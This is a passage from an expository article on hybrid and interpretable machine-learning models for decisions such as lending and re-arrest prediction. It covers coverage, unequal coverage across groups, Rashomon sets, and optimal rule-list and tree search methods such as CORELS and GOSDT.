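| 50% | 19% | 0.19 + 0.5β |
| 100% | 20% | 0.20 |

The middle system beats the first only if β is above 0.08, and beats the last only if β is below 0.02. No value of β satisfies both, so a penalty never selects the middle system, even though it is the most accurate choice for a bank that must cover at least half its applicants. Using a penalty instead of a limit can add nearly 25 percentage points of error in Schwartz and colleagues' constructed data, but it changed the average score by less than 0.3 points in their experiments on real data.

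HybridCORELS also produces a proof that no other list made from the candidate rules would have scored better. The experiments used 230 to 300 candidate rules per dataset. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) states that the proof applies to the interpretable component, and it does not cover the quality of the black box.

The coverage guarantee applies to the training data, and coverage may differ for new applicants. Frost and colleagues give a formula for the number of training cases needed to keep the difference small. With three rules chosen from 300 candidates and 70% coverage, about 368,000 cases are needed to be 95% sure that both the coverage and the rules' error rate are within five percentage points of their true values. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer seem to be enough in practice. Ferry and colleagues found that coverage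 was very close on test and training data, even for the re-arrest dataset, which has only 6,150 people.

Exact search can be slow, and Ferry and colleagues stopped each run after an hour. Frost and colleagues offer a faster method with a weaker guarantee. At each step, it adds the rule with the lowest mistake rate on newly covered cases, choosing only among rules that would cover a reasonable number of them. It stops when it reaches the required coverage. If the best possible list has *k* rules, coverage *c* and mistake rate *b*, this method can find a list with at most 4*k* rules, coverage of at least *c*/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4*b*. For a best list with three rules, 70% coverage and 5% mistakes, that means at most 12 rules, at least 35% coverage and at most 20% mistakes. The new rules may also be longer, since each can combine up to *k* of the original conditions. The worst of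 these outcomes would be unlikely to satisfy a bank, but the other fast methods have no such guarantee.

### Which model to train first

Hybrid Rule Set, the two-threshold model and Companion Rule List all begin with a finished black box and fit the readable part around it. Ferry and colleagues call this the *Post-Black-Box* approach. Its main advantage is that the search for rules can account for the black box's mistakes. If the black box often misjudges self-employed applicants, the search is likely to find a rule that handles them well, because such a rule improves the score. A company can also use the black box it already has.

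Ferry and colleagues propose the reverse order, *Pre-Black-Box*, in which the algorithm learns the rules first and then trains a black box for the cases they leave. The black box can specialise in those cases, but the rules can't correct its errors because they are learned before it. HybridCORELS has a version for each order.

Without a black box, the algorithm can't count errors on the uncovered cases, so it assumes the future black box will get everything right except where that is impossible. If two applicants have identical records and only one of them repaid, any model must be wrong about one of them. The algorithm therefore minimises the rules' own errors plus these unavoidable errors among the remaining cases. When Ferry and colleagues ignored the unavoidable errors, the resulting hybrids did worse at medium and high coverage. Because no rule can make fewer errors than the assumed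 black box, adding a rule never reduces the error count, and the algorithm adds rules only to reach the required coverage.

The obvious way to specialise the black box is to train it only on the cases that the rules don't cover. But if the rules cover 95% of 1,000 cases, it would have just 50 to learn from and might memorise them. Ferry and colleagues instead train it on all the cases and give the uncovered ones more weight. Each covered case has a weight of 1 and each uncovered case has a weight of e^α (they then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1). If the rules cover 700 of 1,000 cases, the choice of α has this effect:

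| α | Weight of an uncovered case | Uncovered cases' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.99% |

At α = 0 there is no specialisation, and at α = 10 the black box practically ignores the covered cases.

Moderate values of α worked best. When the black box was AdaBoost, α = 2 improved its test accuracy on the cases left to it in 93% of the experiments. Stronger specialisation sometimes reduced that accuracy when coverage was very high. The largest improvement was 2.27 percentage points, in a hybrid whose interpretable model had to cover at least 95% of cases. The black box decided only about one case in 20 there, so this would have raised the whole system's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

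In the earlier example, the black box made 94 errors on the 300 uncovered cases. If specialisation reduced these to 88, the hybrid would make 148 errors in total, two fewer than the original black box. Ferry and colleagues mention a third approach, training both parts together, which could in theory beat either order. They leave it to future work because it would require a single method that handles both parts, and because analysts could no longer use any black box they liked.

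It is unclear how much the readable part gains from taking the black box into account. Pan and colleagues report that Companion Rule List did better than rule lists trained independently and paired with a black box afterwards. But those lists were trained for accuracy on all cases, whereas Companion Rule List is trained directly for a good trade-off at every stopping point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the black box's predictions.

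Schwartz and colleagues provide a cleaner test using decision trees. Their simplest method grows an ordinary tree without using the black box, then decides which end points should pass their cases on to it. Suppose an end point has 100 training cases, and its best single answer is wrong on 20 of them. If the black box is wrong on 12 and the penalty is 0.05 per case passed on, the total for passing them on is 12 + 5 = 17. This is less than 20, so the tree passes the cases on. If the black box is wrong on 16, the total is 21 and the tree keeps them.

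They compared this with two methods that use the black box's predictions while building the tree, one of which searches for the best tree exactly. Averaged over 15 real datasets, the methods' overall scores were within 0.6 percentage points of one another. (The average leaves out three artificial puzzles on which ordinary tree-growing is known to fail, and two large datasets on which the exact search ran out of memory.)

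Schwartz and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the more sophisticated methods can gain. If the black box is equally accurate in every region, and the ordinary tree is as good as any tree that never defers, then the converted tree's error rate is at most 12.5 percentage points above the best achievable with a penalty at the same coverage. The limit is tighter when the tree is accurate. For a tree with a 10% error rate, it is 0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 8 points. These limits are much larger than the differences in the experiments, so they only partly explain the experimental results. On an artificial dataset where the black box's accuracy varied by region, the methods that used its predictions did better. Before choosing a method, a bank could check for such variation by comparing its black box's error rates across different kinds of applicant.

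### Will a hybrid work on new cases?

Dividing the cases also divides the evidence about each part, which could make it harder to learn a hybrid that works on new cases. Ferry and colleagues prove that learning is nevertheless possible under these assumptions:

- The training cases are independent random draws from the population that the hybrid will face.
- The number of possible hybrids is finite.
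- At least one of them makes no errors at all on that population.
- Training picks a hybrid with the fewest errors on the training cases, which under the previous assumption means none.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that the trained hybrid's true error rate exceeds any chosen level. If both parts receive some cases, the limit falls as the number of training cases grows. It also depends on the coverage and on how many simple and complex models are possible.

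The number of models matters because a larger collection is more likely to include one that fits the training cases by luck. In an example from Ferry and colleagues, the simple models are small decision trees, of which there are about 3 × 10¹⁸. By a standard result that their proof relies on, about 910 cases are enough to be 95% sure that a tree with no training errors is wrong on at most 5% of new cases. For a collection a billion times larger, the number is about 1,330. In their example, the limit is tightest at an intermediate level of coverage, a "sweet spot" where each part has enough cases for its complexity. The sweet spot moves to lower coverage if the black box is more complex, and to higher coverage if there is more data.

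Ferry and colleagues warn that the limit is loose and that the sweet spots in their example don't indicate the best coverage in practice. The limit also depends on the true coverage in the population, which an analyst can only estimate. The third assumption is perhaps the most unrealistic for decisions about people. Two people with the same age, sex and criminal record can have different outcomes, and when they do, no model that uses only those features can be perfect. The theorem gives an analyst a reason to try several levels of coverage, but the analyst can only find the best one by testing them on held-out data.

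### Dividing each prediction instead

All the methods so far divide the cases. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, divide each prediction. An additive model supplies one readable curve per feature, and boosted trees correct what the curves get wrong:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + κ(x).

The last term, κ(x), is the correction, and nobody can break it down by feature. In one example, the model predicts that a person earns $150,000. The curves contribute $40,000 for a PhD, $80,000 for a degree in computer science and $20,000 for working in California, and the black box adds $10,000 for the combination.

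PIE's training alternates between adjusting the curves, with the trees held fixed, and adding a small tree that fits some of the remaining error. One penalty limits the number of features with curves, and another limits the size of the trees and of their corrections. PIE puts all combinations of features into one unreadable term, whereas the explainable boosting machine adds readable terms for selected pairs.

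Wang and colleagues measure how much of the model is readable as the variation that the curves explain on their own, divided by the variation that the whole model explains. On eight datasets, this share ranged from about 20%, for energy use, to 100%. A low share means that the trees account for most of the variation the model explains.

This method gives people only part of the reason for a result, unless the correction is zero. The curves are faithful because they are part of the calculation, but they may not determine the result. Suppose a bank approves applicants with a total above zero. If an applicant's curves add up to 0.3 and the correction is −0.5, the bank refuses them even though the readable part favours approval. The readable share doesn't rule this out, because it describes the whole dataset, not individual applicants. The applicant also can't use the income curve to work out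 what a pay rise would do, because the correction may change too.

PIE discourages large corrections but sets no strict cap on them. If the correction could never exceed 0.2 in either direction, the curves would give a complete reason for the decision on every applicant whose curves added up to more than 0.2 or less than −0.2. The model would then work much like Wang and Lin's hybrid with two thresholds.

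Wang and colleagues asked 57 students of computer science, statistics or business, most of them in their twenties, to rate how easy several models were to understand. When the correction made up 10% of the prediction, the students rated PIE almost as highly as a linear model with seven features, and above one with 14. At 40%, PIE's ratings fell, and some students called the model vague and less trustworthy. The survey did not test whether they could predict what a model would do or notice when the correction had reversed a decision.

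## What do hybrid models gain, and who is left with the black box?

A hybrid is worth building only if its rules can take over many cases without making the whole system much less accurate. Wang and Lin tested this on four public datasets by plotting accuracy against coverage, the share of cases the rules handle, from the black box alone to a purely interpretable model. For comparison, they trained ordinary trees and rule models with fewer than 30 rules or end points.

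| Task | Best black box | Best tree or rule model | Hybrid's accuracy as coverage rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (census) | 86.2% | 85.0% | Nearly flat up to about 50% coverage |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | Rises slightly up to 80%, then drops quickly |
| Accepting a coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | Falls steadily |
| Police frisking someone they stop | 70.2% | 67.9% | Falls steadily |

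On the census data, one or two rules were enough for the flat part of the curve. The steady fall matters more for coupons than for police stops. For coupons, the black box was almost ten percentage points ahead of the best tree, so a shop that wanted full coverage would give up a lot. For police stops, the difference was just over two points.

The juvenile data come from a survey that asked children about violence they had experienced. One hybrid uses XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees, as its black box:

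1. If someone has attacked the child with a weapon, someone has threatened the child with a gun or knife without using it, and the child's friends have deliberately damaged other people's property, predict delinquency.
2. Otherwise, if nobody has attacked the child without a weapon in a way that seemed meant to kill or seriously injure, no friend has sold hard drugs or stolen anything worth more than $50, and not all the friends have deliberately damaged property, predict no delinquency.
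3. Otherwise, ask XGBoost.

The two rules decide 80% of the test cases. The hybrid is 90.6% accurate and XGBoost alone is 90.4% accurate, a difference of about two of the roughly 800 children in the test set. Using the rules therefore doesn't lower accuracy, but a difference this small is not good evidence that the rules improve it.

Because people can read the rules, they can find fault with them. The survey let children answer "not sure" or refuse to answer, and the second rule treats both like a "no". A child who refuses to say whether a friend sells drugs can therefore get the favourable prediction.

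### Larger comparisons

Ferry and colleagues compared four methods on three datasets, with three kinds of black box and five random splits of the data. On both census datasets, one about income and one about employment in Texas, HybridCORELS reached about 70% coverage with the same accuracy as the black box. These are examples from one split of the employment data, with AdaBoost as the black box:

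| Method | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion Rule List | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

Ferry and colleagues picked each example for its high test accuracy, so the figures are slightly flattering.

On the COMPAS re-arrest data, the version of HybridCORELS that learns its rules first was most accurate at middling coverage, where it beat the black box. The three-rule hybrid shown earlier, which leaves everyone under 24 to a random forest, had 42.7% coverage and was right on 68.1% of test cases, more than the forest alone. Ferry and colleagues think the simple rules may keep the system from fitting the training data too closely, but they leave the explanation to future work.

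Rudin herself has worked on hybrids. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, which she wrote with Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), replaces the rules with a chain of small decision trees. Each tree either decides a case or passes it to the next, and the black box gets only the cases that every tree passes on. With the trees deciding about 60% of cases, this hybrid came within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets tested. None of the older methods could do that without leaving most cases to the black box.

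The next table shows the accuracy of hybrids that had to cover at least 75% of cases.

| Task | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| FICO (credit) | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Credit card default | 82.0% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 67.3% | 66.9% | 67.6% |

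For housing, phishing and wine, the hybrid recovers most or all of the accuracy that a single tree loses. For credit and re-arrest, the single tree was within 0.7 points of XGBoost, so a black box could improve accuracy only slightly. A lender with results like these could use the tree for everybody, as Rudin recommends. The hybrid did slightly worse than XGBoost on COMPAS, so the gain Ferry and colleagues found may depend on their method or their version of the data.

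### Coverage changes from run to run

Ferry and colleagues found that Companion Rule List's coverage varied between runs on the census income data, as it did on the re-arrest data. In half of the runs, a user who wanted at least 25% coverage would have had to accept about 50%.

A bank that retrains its hybrid every year could therefore leave many more applicants than the year before without a readable reason for the decision on their application. The minimum coverage in HybridCORELS prevents this, but it guarantees only how many people the rules cover, and the rules may cover different people each year.

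### What coverage doesn't measure

Coverage also doesn't show which decisions people can read. One of Wang and Lin's hybrid models for predicting census income covers 71.6% of cases with two rules and is 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. Both rules predict an income below $50,000, so every prediction of a higher income comes from AdaBoost.

In lending, the same pattern could leave the people who most need a reason without one. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants. Its rules approve 700 of them, and its black box approves 100 and refuses 200. The rules cover 70% of applicants, but none of those refused can read why. To notice this, the bank would need to calculate coverage separately for refusals.

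The uncovered cases also tend to be harder. Heile and colleagues measured error rates for a simpler hybrid, in which a single tree decides some cases and passes the rest to the black box:

| Task | Error on covered cases | Error on uncovered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Demand for hire bikes | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Wine quality | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| FICO (credit) | 25.6% | 36.4% |
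| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 31.6% | 36.2% |

People whose cases go to the black box are less likely to get a readable reason and more likely to get a wrong prediction. Some of these cases would be hard for any model, but training can make the problem worse. If the black box has memorised part of the training data, it looks unusually accurate there, so the hybrid learns to send it similar cases. The black box then does worse on new cases of that kind. To reduce this problem, Heile and colleagues retrain the black box after each tree, giving full weight to the cases that remain and less weight to other cases the further they are from the remaining ones.

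The hybrid's own explanation for an uncovered case is only that no rule applied. This fully explains why the case went to the black box, but it doesn't explain the prediction. A 22-year-old defendant could learn from the three-rule hybrid that their case went to the random forest because of their age, but they still wouldn't know why the forest predicted an arrest.

Rudin's objections to black boxes and their surrogates apply in full to the people whose cases a hybrid model sends to the black box. A surrogate may even be less accurate for them than for other people, since their cases went to the black box partly because the hybrid had no short rule that worked well enough for them.

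If the black box may take up to half of the cases, the readable trees in Heile and colleagues' hybrids can come within two points of XGBoost while putting an average case through at most about eight tests. A COMPAS case that the readable trees don't cover goes through about 1,000 tests in XGBoost, or about 800 after removing those whose answer is already known from the earlier trees.

### Can experts review the remaining cases?

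Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could check the black box's decisions. Higher coverage would leave the committee with fewer cases, so it could spend more time on each. This is a reasonable use of limited time if most of the mistakes are in the cases the black box decides.

Whether they are depends on the task. Suppose 30% of cases go to the black box, and the error rates are the ones in the table above. For phishing websites, the share of all errors that the committee would have a chance to catch is

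(0.3 × 11.8) / (0.3 × 11.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 88%.

The same calculation gives 38% for FICO and 33% for COMPAS. A committee that reviewed a random 30% of cases would see about 30% of the errors, so concentrating on uncovered cases would hardly help with COMPAS, the re-arrest data. Most of the errors would be in decisions made by the rules.

The committee's job would also be harder than it looks from the numbers. The black box gives them a prediction without reasons, so they would have to judge each case from the file. Errors made by the rules are easier to challenge, because a defence lawyer can read the rule and argue that it shouldn't apply.

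Another option is to replace the black box with a final interpretable model. Heile and colleagues put a single tree at the end of the chain, so every case got a readable decision. This was more accurate on most datasets than using one tree for everything, but people have to read several trees instead of one.

### Unequal coverage

If some people must get black-box decisions, it matters who they are. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, propose one measure for groups and another for individuals. A group's coverage is the share of its members whose cases the interpretable part decides. The *interpretability coverage disparity* is

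highest group coverage − lowest group coverage.

If the rules decide 80% of men's cases and 50% of women's, the disparity is 0.3. The measure doesn't depend on the predictions, so the disparity could be large even if the hybrid rejects men's and women's loan applications at the same rate.

The measure for individuals starts from the fact that many different hybrids can be about equally accurate (researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set). Some of these hybrids may decide a person's case by a rule while others send it to the black box. If a share *q* of them use a rule, the person's *interpretability coverage arbitrariness* is

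1 − 2 × |*q* − ½|.

This value is 0 if all the hybrids treat the person the same way, 1 if they split evenly, and 0.2 if 90% of them cover the person.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested Hybrid Rule Set, Companion Rule List and both versions of HybridCORELS on COMPAS, the census income data and a larger employment dataset, comparing groups by age, gender and race. They chose ten settings for each method and trained each setting once on the original training data and 1,000 times on random resamples of it, which produced 10,010 hybrids per method. Each hybrid used a random forest as its black box. After removing duplicates, they sorted the hybrids into four bands of coverage, kept those with nearly the best training accuracy in their band, and measured coverage on test data.

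The share of cases decided by the rules rather than the black box differed substantially between groups in almost every setting. In several, the disparity was close to 1.0, meaning the rules decided nearly every case in one group and the black box nearly every case in another. On COMPAS, Hybrid Rule Set generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other groups.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave the causes of these gaps to future work, but suspect they come from correlations between group membership, the other features and the outcomes. Rules based on age or criminal record can produce such gaps even if they don't use race. For example, the three-rule hybrid covers no one under 24, so any racial group with a larger share of young defendants would tend to have lower coverage.

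The disparities were usually largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%. In 29 of the 36 combinations of method, dataset and attribute, the disparity rose significantly towards the middle bands and then fell or levelled off. This is partly arithmetic. If two groups are the same size and overall coverage is 90%, the disparity can't exceed 0.2, which happens when one group has 100% coverage and the other has 80%. At 50% overall coverage, it can reach 1. High overall coverage protects a small group much less, though. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, a hybrid can reach 90% coverage without covering anyone in the group.

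Arbitrariness was also highest at middling coverage for all four methods. A defendant might get a readable reason from one hybrid model and none from another that is just as accurate, only because the two were trained on slightly different samples of past cases.

### Equalising coverage

To reduce the disparities, Jabbar Zare and colleagues added a disparity limit to HybridCORELS. Whenever the search finds a rule list that would be the best so far, it checks the list's disparity on the training data and rejects the list if that exceeds the limit. The limit was 0.05 in most of the experiments.

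On test data, the limit made disparities much smaller and more consistent. Accuracy barely changed, and sometimes improved, while the rule lists grew only slightly, if at all. This suggests that the large disparities were mostly unnecessary, since hybrids with small ones could be about as accurate. A bank that uses HybridCORELS could therefore set such a limit with little effect on accuracy or rule length. The study did not test a similar change to Hybrid Rule Set or Companion Rule List.

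The limit also often made the predictions fairer. One common test of fairness compares how often a model flags people who are later re-arrested between groups. In the highest band of coverage on COMPAS, tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the average difference in this rate between men and women from about 0.25 to about 0.18. The improvement was smaller or inconsistent in some other settings.

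Arbitrariness stayed about the same, and a simple case shows why. Suppose one hybrid covers half of the men and half of the women, and an equally accurate one covers the other half of each. Both have a disparity of zero, but every person's arbitrariness is 1. Arbitrariness is also hard to limit during training, because it depends on a collection of models and the algorithm trains only one.

Equal coverage may not give the groups equal understanding, either. Jabbar Zare and colleagues propose user studies to test whether covering more people in a disadvantaged group helps them understand the decisions made about them.

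### Evidence from real use

All of these results come from existing public datasets, and none of the studies followed a hybrid that a bank, court or hospital was using to make decisions. The experiments therefore can't show how a refused applicant would react to learning that no rule applied to them, or whether staff would check those cases more carefully than the rest. In 2023, Ferry and colleagues described hybrids as "under-studied and under-used" in research on interpretability, and thought the existing ones were not user-friendly enough for wide application. They have published HybridCORELS as a free Python package, which removes one obstacle to using them.

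## Why might an accurate interpretable model exist, and how is it found?

A bank doesn't need a hybrid if one readable model is accurate enough for all its applicants. Rudin thinks such models often exist. Her technical reason is that a great many models usually perform about equally well on a table of past cases, and if they are varied enough, some of them are probably simple.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* of a class of models F as

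R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }.

Here L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the largest extra error that still counts as "about as good". If the best model has an error of 30% and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F with an error of 31% or less. Some papers, including one by Jabbar Zare and colleagues, make the margin relative to the lowest error, so a margin of 1% would include only models with an error of 30.3% or less.

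Every class of models has a Rashomon set, even if the best model in the class is poor. The set supports Rudin's argument only if the class F is broad enough to include the black boxes as well as the simple models.

### When a test can't pick a winner

Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 applicants and it is right about 70% of them. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

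so the model's true accuracy could easily be anything from 67% to 73%. Many models will score within that range.

Testing two models on the same applicants is more precise than testing them on different ones, because only the cases where the models disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the first model is correct on 55 of those and the second on 45. The first is ahead by one percentage point, but 100 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The bank therefore has no good evidence that the first model is better, though it hasn't proved that the two are equal either. With 100,000 applicants and the same proportions, a one-point lead would be ten times its standard error.

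Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report that most of the seven kinds of model they tried on the FICO credit data had similar accuracy but relied on different features. When they scrambled an external risk score, the error measure rose by 18% for the boosted trees and by 1% for a two-layer additive model. When they scrambled the share of available credit in use, the error measure rose by 23% for logistic regression and did not change for the additive model.

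Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that he was comparing black boxes with plain linear models and with trees from his own algorithm, CART, which doesn't search for the best tree. She also recalls Breiman's exchange with Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data, and that one of his additive scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for this kind of data.

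### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr try to show when a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. Their main theorem has two important assumptions:

- Every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that the two give similar outputs across the possible cases.
- The measure of error is smooth, so models with similar outputs have similar errors. (The plain error rate isn't smooth in this sense, because a tiny change in a probability can flip a decision.)

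Suppose each model is a point in space, and a ball around one of the good complex models is wide enough to reach the nearest simple model. If the Rashomon set contains the whole ball, it also contains that simple model. If it contains ten such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least ten simple models.

In a cruder version of the argument, the simple models are treated as a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose 1% of 100,000 complex models are good. A random sample of 526 would miss all the good ones about 0.5% of the time. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models to have about the same chance of missing them all.

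Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, and their own measurements support that description. They estimated what share of decision trees seven levels deep were good on 38 public datasets. Even the shares they class as large were around 10⁻³⁷ per cent. At that rate, a random sample of simple models would almost never include a good one, so the argument depends on the first assumption, that simple models are spread out among the complex ones. If the simple models are clustered together instead, a large Rashomon set can contain none of them. Most of the theory's conditions are hard to check for real data and algorithms.

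The experiments support this indirectly. Wherever the share of good trees was large, five algorithms of varying complexity had training accuracies within about five percentage points of one another, and all of them did nearly as well on new data. But the margin θ that defined the Rashomon set was also five points, so a simple model at the edge of the set would make 50 more mistakes per 1,000 people than the best model. Many banks and most defendants would not consider that "about as good".

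### Why noisy outcomes help

Whether someone will be arrested within two years depends partly on events that nobody can foresee, such as whether they find a job. Researchers call this unpredictability *noise*. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that it leads to simple models in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, its error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of an error rate *e* is *e*(1 − *e*), so it goes from 0.09 to 0.19.
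2. With more variable errors, a model's performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to its performance on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this on held-out data and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so an even simpler one may be good too.

The fourth step is the least obvious. As trees get deeper, the number of possible trees grows much faster than the number of good ones. Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved this under certain conditions and found the same pattern, for trees or linear models, in 19 datasets. When they randomly reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets better than their theorems do.

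The second step depends on the amount of data as well as on the noise. In their formula, the main term for the gap between training and new cases grows with √(variance / number of cases), so doubling the variance increases that term as much as halving the number of cases. A lender with millions of past loans may therefore be able to support a more complex model than a hospital with a few thousand patients, even if their outcomes are equally noisy. Noise also depends on what the dataset records, so a lender may be able to reduce it by buying better data about its applicants.

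### Where the argument gives no assurance

If the outcome follows exactly from the inputs by a complicated rule, very few models may be good, and they may all be complicated. Rudin and colleagues point out that imitating a black box is a problem of this kind, because its outputs contain no noise. A small tree may therefore be a poor surrogate for a black box and still predict the real outcomes just as well as the black box does. This gives a bank a reason to train its simple model on what borrowers actually did. (Clean data can be easy if the classes are far apart. Almost any method can recognise the handwritten digits in a well-known practice dataset.)

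Simple models can fail when features interact strongly, even if the data are noisy. Suppose ten yes-or-no features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, and the outcome is "yes" whenever an odd number of them are "yes", with 10% of outcomes reversed at random. A model that learned the rule would be 90% accurate. An additive model with one curve per feature would be right half the time, and so would any tree that tests fewer than ten features on each path. A tree that captures the rule needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points. No small tree is nearly as accurate as the model that learned the rule, so the theorem's first assumption fails. Real tabular data rarely look like this, but the theory does not rule it out.

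The third gap is raw images and text. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't depend on chance, so the label has little noise. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate such problems, and says the Rashomon effect may be weaker when problems aren't noisy.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard algorithms, such as boosted trees, a random forest and logistic regression, before starting a long search for a simple model. If their results are similar, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed. Similar results don't prove that the set is large, since they also occurred on datasets where the estimated share of good models was small. If the black boxes are much more accurate than the other models, an accurate simple model may still exist, but the argument gives no reason to expect one.

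### How CORELS searches for a rule list

Even if an accurate small model exists, an algorithm has to find it. Older methods such as CART are greedy, meaning they choose the split that helps most at each step and never revise it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* warns that a greedy method may use 200 conditions where five would do. When the resulting model does badly, the analyst can't tell whether small models are unable to fit the data or the algorithm missed a good one.

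Newer methods search for the model with the lowest total of training error and a penalty, λ, for each rule, end point or feature.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) does this for rule lists with CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three-rule list for re-arrest. The analyst supplies the candidate rules. With 300 candidates, there are about 27 million ordered lists of three rules and 2.3 trillion of five, so CORELS needs a way to reject most lists without scoring them.

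It uses a search method called branch and bound, which builds lists one rule at a time. A later rule can't correct an earlier rule's mistake, because the earlier rule has already decided the case. The errors of the rules so far, plus their size penalty, are therefore a lower limit (a *bound*) on the score of every list that begins with them.

For example, let there be 1,000 training cases and let λ be 0.01. The best list found so far has three rules and makes 300 errors, so it scores 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33. CORELS now considers two other rules, which decide 700 cases and get 305 of them wrong. Their bound is

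0.305 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.325.

This is below 0.33, so the two-rule list could still beat that score, but only if its default answer made fewer than five errors on the other 300 cases. Any longer list that starts with these two rules must score at least 0.325 + 0.01 = 0.335, so CORELS discards all such lists. Checking just two rules therefore removes 298 lists with one more rule, 88,506 with two more and about 26 million with three more.

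Three rules can appear in six orders, and every order decides the same set of cases, so CORELS also takes the shortcut of extending only the order that makes the fewest errors. Angelino and colleagues say they couldn't solve most problems of a reasonable size without this shortcut. The search ends when every list has been scored or ruled out, which proves that the best one found is the best possible.

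In experiments with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and took up to about ten minutes to prove that it was the best. Ferry and colleagues note that, given enough time and memory, CORELS would reach the same optimal score regardless of the order in which it explored the lists. The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate rules, so a different list could still do better on new cases or by using other rules.

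### Trees, points and curves

GOSDT applies the same kind of search to decision trees. This is harder because there are many more trees of a given depth than rule lists. GOSDT also needs yes-or-no conditions, and a feature such as income with 500 different values has 499 possible cut-offs. One remedy is to train boosted trees first and consider only the cut-offs they use. This makes the search much faster, but its proof then covers only trees built from those cut-offs. Rudin and colleagues report that GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven end points for the FICO data, and that the tree was about as accurate as the best black boxes.

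Scoring systems need whole-number points. An analyst could fit a logistic regression and round its weights, but rounding can ruin the model. Weights of 0.4, 0.8 and −1.2 become 0, 1 and −1, which drops the first feature and makes the other two equally important. RiskSLIM instead searches the whole numbers directly. It allows each feature between −10 and 10 points and minimises

average logistic loss + λ × number of features with non-zero points.

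If each feature can take 21 point values, ten features allow 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, sets of points. RiskSLIM searches for a set with a low logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. This loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat plane that touches it at one place lies below it everywhere else. RiskSLIM uses such planes as a lower limit on the loss and adds more where the limit is too loose. It can stop when the loss of the best set of points it has found meets that limit. According to Rudin, this type of method can handle any number of training cases and a moderate number of features in a few minutes.

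FasterRisk skips the proof to save time. It first finds good models with fractional weights and few features, then multiplies the weights by various factors before rounding. Multiplying the weights above by 2.5 gives 1, 2 and −3, so rounding doesn't change them.

Explainable boosting machines are built in small steps, without a search for the optimal model. Training starts with a very small tree that uses only the first feature and corrects a little of the model's error. The next tree does the same with the second feature, and the algorithm cycles through all the features this way, often for thousands of rounds. Because each tree uses one feature, the algorithm can add up all the trees for a feature, such as income, to get a single curve. Cycling through the features in small steps also keeps the model from attributing the shared effect of two similar features entirely to the first. Afterwards,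 the algorithm can look for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error and add a term for each pair. It normally keeps a curve for every feature, so a table with 100 columns produces 100 curves to read. FastSparse, another method for additive models, limits the number of features. It took 3.15 seconds to build a model for the FICO data that uses 11 of the 23 features.

| Method | Form | Proves its model is the best? | Size and time |
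|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS | Rule list | Yes, for the given candidate rules | Hundreds of rules, thousands of cases; seconds to find, about 10 minutes to prove |
| GOSDT | Decision tree | Yes, for the given cut-offs | Seconds for a seven-leaf tree on credit data |
| RiskSLIM | Points | Yes, or nearly | Any number of cases, a moderate number of features; minutes |
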